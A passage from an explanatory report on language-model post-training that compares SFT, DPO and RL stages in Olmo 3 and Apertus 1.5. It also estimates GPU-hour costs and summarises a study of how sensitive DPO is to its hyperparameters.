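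The Instruct model's SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint rather than from the base model. In a development version, this raised the average score from 44.5 to 47.8 without making answers noticeably longer.

### Preference pairs from a strong and a weak model

For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues built 200,000 preference pairs by taking every chosen answer from Qwen3 32B and every rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. No person or judge model compared the answers. The method, called delta learning, assumes that the difference in quality between the two answers matters more than the quality of either.

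A test on a 7-billion-parameter development model supports this. The model averaged 70.3 over ten benchmarks after SFT. Further SFT on the chosen answers lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the preference pairs raised it to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the chosen answers were no better than the examples the model had already seen, so it had nothing more to learn from imitating them. Zephyr's scores also fell after extra SFT on the best answers in its preference data.

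Pan, Cai and colleagues' formula offers an explanation. Under this formula, an answer gains probability if it is more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. A good reasoning habit that the weak model lacks can therefore gain probability, even if the chosen answers are unremarkable overall.

For the Instruct model, the team first tried to modernise the method used to create OLMo 2's preference data, in which many models answer each prompt and a judge model scores the answers. The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter development model.

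| Preference pairs used for DPO | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2's pairs | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and newer answering models | 55.4 |
| The same, always including weak models | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Strong-model answer over weak-model answer | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and strong-over-weak pairs together | 60.4 |

Better models and a better judge brought no improvement, probably because all the answers were now good, which left little contrast within pairs. Deliberately making the rejected answers worse added two points. These weak answers were still not gibberish, since Qwen3 0.6B averaged 35.1 on the ten Think benchmarks, compared with 83.2 for Qwen3 32B. Combining the two kinds of pair added 2.8 points over strong-over-weak pairs alone, the largest gain, but about two-thirds of it came from a single benchmark, BBH.

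Scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, were still rising at that point. The team therefore tuned the number of pairs along with the learning rate.

### What DPO added after SFT

These are the scores of the 32-billion-parameter models after each stage. Olmo 3.1 Think comes from continuing the Think model's reinforcement learning (RL) run. LiveCodeBench tests programming.

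| Benchmark | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL (3.0) | Think: RL (3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
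| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

DPO improved both models at mathematics, programming and chat. On IFEval, a test of exact instruction following, it lowered the Think model's score and left the Instruct model's almost unchanged. On IFBench, a second test of the same skill, it raised the Instruct model's score from 29.7 to 36.3. RL, in which a program checked the answers, raised both models' scores on both tests. However, RL undid part of DPO's gain in chat, and the longer run on the Think model undid all of it, returning the AlpacaEval score to 69.1.

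DPO lowered the Instruct model's safety score by about three points, although roughly a tenth of the preference prompts came from safety datasets. The 7-billion-parameter version's score rose from 89.5 to 89.9. A single safety score doesn't show whether a model answered more harmful requests or refused more harmless ones.

### Whether DPO helped the later reinforcement learning

Ettinger and colleagues ran the same 1,000 steps of RL on the 7-billion-parameter Think model with and without DPO beforehand:

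| Training | Average over ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then RL | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then RL | 74.1 |

The full sequence scored highest, and DPO alone did slightly better than RL alone. Ettinger and colleagues describe DPO as preparing the model for RL. The averages support a weaker claim, that most of the gain from DPO remained after RL. DPO did not make RL more effective, since RL added 1.8 points without DPO and 1.4 points after it. Each score also comes from one evaluation run, and GPQA, a noisy science test, accounts for about a third of the final 2.2-point difference.

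The team also gave each model up to 32 attempts at every AIME problem and counted the problems it solved at least once. The DPO model solved more than the SFT model, even with all 32 attempts. Solving more problems should help RL, which can only reinforce solutions that the model sometimes finds.

Stronger models write longer answers, so the strong-over-weak pairs also teach a model to be wordy. For the Instruct model's chat data, Ettinger and colleagues kept only pairs whose answers differed by 100 tokens or less. This lowered the DPO model's scores, particularly in maths, but RL then ran more steadily and produced a better final model. They suggest that a concise model makes better use of the limit on answer length during RL (8,000 tokens for the smaller model).

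### Reinforcement learning straight from the base model

DeepSeek's R1-Zero popularised applying RL directly to a base model, without SFT or DPO. Ettinger and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, in separate runs for mathematics, programming, instruction following and a mixture that also included general chat. For mathematics they used about 13,300 problems, leaving out any that the base model solved in all eight attempts.

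Accuracy on AIME rose steeply for the first couple of hundred steps, then slowly. The share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts also rose, so the model solved some problems it had previously failed in every attempt. Every skill improved in the mixed run, but less than in a run devoted to that skill.

Plain prompts worked much better than chat templates, because the base model had seen almost no text in that format. An RL developer can adapt the prompt to the base model, whereas Zephyr's DPO-only model had to learn an unfamiliar chat template.

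The pre-training data also mattered. Olmo 3's last stages of pre-training included instructions and worked reasoning, so its base model had learned from more than ordinary web text. When the team tried RL on an early version pre-trained with too little reasoning data, the answers didn't grow longer and the model didn't learn to check its work or backtrack from mistakes.

Some base models improve at maths even when RL rewards their answers at random, which suggests that they had memorised the test problems. Olmo 3 did not improve under random rewards, which rules out this explanation for its gains.

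These runs show that RL can work without SFT or DPO when a program can check the answers, but they don't show that the resulting model would be a good assistant. The team also published no DPO run from the same base model for comparison.

### DPO in the open recipes of 2026

Apertus 1.5, which ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in October 2026, uses RL and DPO in the opposite order to Olmo 3. Its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models go through SFT, then RL with automatic checks, then DPO. The smaller model has a short final stage that trains it to follow a published charter of values.

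The 8-billion-parameter model was trained with online DPO, in which it wrote 12 answers to each prompt and a judge model picked the best and worst. Xu and colleagues also applied single stages of the recipe to the SFT model, which separates the effect of fresh answers from that of the rest. Multi-IF extends IFEval to conversations with several turns.

| Training given to Apertus 1.5 8B | IFEval | Multi-IF |
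|---|---|---|
| SFT | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| SFT, then offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| SFT, then online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| SFT, then RL | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| SFT, then RL, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Offline DPO left the IFEval score almost unchanged, as it had for the Olmo 3 Instruct model. Online DPO matched RL on IFEval, although its judge rated general helpfulness and no program checked whether responses followed the instructions. The gap between offline and online DPO was smaller on broader tests. In an earlier comparison on an intermediate model, offline DPO raised the average score on the benchmarks used in development by 2.6 points and online DPO raised it by 3.2. On held-out benchmarks, the gains were 1.5 and 2.7 points.

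Online DPO alone made the 70-billion-parameter model's answers short and brittle, so the team ran offline DPO first. Over both DPO stages, the model's average answer grew from 253 to 495 tokens and its AlpacaEval score rose from 25.9 to 59.4. The longer answers may explain part of the higher score. The higher score and the fall in Olmo 3's AlpacaEval scores during RL are a reason to put preference training last when chat quality is the main aim. Neither team has published a run of its recipe in the opposite order, which would test this idea properly.

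*Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, has no DPO stage. It uses RL against a public reward model so that the model trains on its own answers instead of a fixed dataset. Online DPO also avoids a fixed dataset, but does so by building preference pairs from the model's current answers. Some 2026 recipes still include DPO, but it is no longer a standard stage, and fixed preference pairs are being replaced by newly generated answers.

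Two recipes are a small sample, and open recipes are not independent. The Apertus team took its preference prompts from Olmo 3 and built its offline pairs on the same principle of maximum contrast. If that principle has a hidden drawback, both models may share it.

### What a whole pipeline costs

Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days from the start of pre-training to the evaluation of the finished model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, reserving the cluster for that long costs $2.75 million. Post-training took about 9 of the 56 days. The GPU-hours in the next table are calculated from the times and GPU counts in the report.

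| Stage | Duration and hardware | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, all parts | About 47 days on 512 to 1,024 GPUs | About 1,040,000 |
| SFT | 36 hours, four learning rates on 256 GPUs each | About 37,000 |
| DPO | 18 hours for a learning-rate sweep, 64 GPUs per job | Up to 1,150 per job |
| RL for Olmo 3 Think | About 5 days | At least 27,000 if on 224 GPUs |
| Further RL for Olmo 3.1 Think | 21 days on 224 GPUs | About 113,000 |

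The report doesn't give the number of learning rates in the DPO sweep. If it covered four, as the SFT sweep did, DPO took up to about 4,600 GPU-hours. The extra RL alone took about 25 times that, or roughly a tenth as much as pre-training. At $2 per GPU-hour, the extra RL would cost about $226,000.

The figure for the first RL stage is uncertain. The model completed 750 steps in those five days but only about 1,550 in the following 21, so the first stage probably ran on more than 224 GPUs.

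Most of the RL compute went into generating answers. The 32-billion-parameter model used 20 machines for generation and 8 for training, and the training machines were idle three-quarters of the time. The 7-billion-parameter Think model's RL run first took about 15 days, and the team later repeated it in 6 with better software.

DPO appears to need little compute in this table partly because the table leaves out the work of producing the preference pairs, which can be large. For Apertus 1.5's offline pairs, 24 models answered about 260,000 prompts, producing 6.2 million answers. A judge model with 235 billion parameters then rated every answer on four qualities, giving about 25 million ratings. Each pair used two of the 24 answers to a prompt, and the rest were discarded. The data is published, so other developers can reuse it without repeating this work.

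Online DPO moves this computation into the training run. For the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, it took just under 12 hours on 24 machines. If each machine had four GPUs, as in the next training stage, the run used up to 1,150 GPU-hours, a third of them for the judge. The 70-billion-parameter model needed 144 machines for a similar time, or up to 6,900 GPU-hours.

All these figures are for finished recipes. Ettinger and colleagues developed theirs on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the 56 days do not include that research. Testing during development took another 10 to 20% of their compute budget. If a team starts without a proven recipe, its failed attempts may use more compute than the final run.

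### The cost of finding good DPO settings

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, measured part of this hidden cost. They fine-tuned five Qwen3 base models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and three Llama models on Olmo 3's public SFT data. They then ran DPO on Olmo 3's preference pairs with 9 to 18 combinations of learning rate and beta per model, and repeated nine combinations for each Qwen model on UltraFeedback. They evaluated the resulting models on eleven benchmarks.

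The study used 11,849 H100 GPU-hours, of which 8,454 went on training and 3,395 on evaluation. This excludes SFT and jobs that crashed.

At 4 billion parameters, the best values of the two settings beat the worst by 295 Elo points, which means winning about 85% of comparisons. DPO improved on the SFT model by 176 points, which means winning about 73%. If that figure refers to the best values, the worst values left the model about 119 points below the SFT model.

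If a recipe's developers say they tried a method and dropped it, readers need the settings and scores to judge whether the method was weak or badly tuned. A few runs with unsuitable settings could make DPO, or a rival such as PPO, look useless.

Settings that worked for one model often failed for another. Mahadik and colleagues ranked the same nine combinations of settings by chat quality at each model size. The rankings were similar for the two smallest Qwen models and for the three largest, but combinations that ranked high in one group tended to rank low in the other. On all benchmarks combined, the best settings for the 1.7-billion-parameter model were the worst of the nine for the 4-billion-parameter model.

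Changing the dataset could be just as damaging. The third column of the next table shows how the best settings for Olmo 3's pairs ranked among the nine when used on UltraFeedback, from 0 (still the best) to 1 (the worst). The last column compares the ranking of settings about 30% of the way through training with the final ranking, where 1 means an identical order.

| Qwen3 model | Average GPU-hours per DPO run | Loss from reusing settings on UltraFeedback | Agreement between early and final rankings |
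|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 23 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 1.7B | 32 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 4B | 99 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 8B | 105 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 14B | 165 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The Apertus team had similar trouble. When the best online settings for its 8-billion-parameter model were used on a 70-billion-parameter model, the larger model's average answer shrank from 280 to 160 tokens. In a search over 16 combinations of settings for a length-normalised form of offline DPO, six failed to improve on the SFT model. In a larger search with the standard loss, however, the ten best of 60 combinations had average scores within half a point of each other.

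The DPO loss on held-out pairs was a poor guide to the best settings. On average, the run with the lowest loss scored about halfway between the best and worst runs, and at 0.6 billion parameters it was the worst for chat. The best settings were fairly consistent across chat benchmarks but often differed across tests of separate skills such as maths and common sense. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate for chat was a fifth of the best rate for the skill tests.

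Early results were more useful, as rankings became informative after 20 to 30% of a run. At 4 billion parameters, the top-ranked combination at 30% also ranked first at the end. A developer could train nine combinations for 30% of a run and finish only the best, which takes the compute of 3.4 full runs instead of nine. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that would reduce training from about 950 GPU-hours to about 360, excluding evaluation.

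The saving is less reliable for larger models, because the early and final rankings agreed less as model size increased. Mahadik and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the differences between settings may be due to chance. With Olmo 3's pairs, the best beta across all benchmarks combined was always 0.01, the lowest value in the shared grid, so a lower value might have done better.
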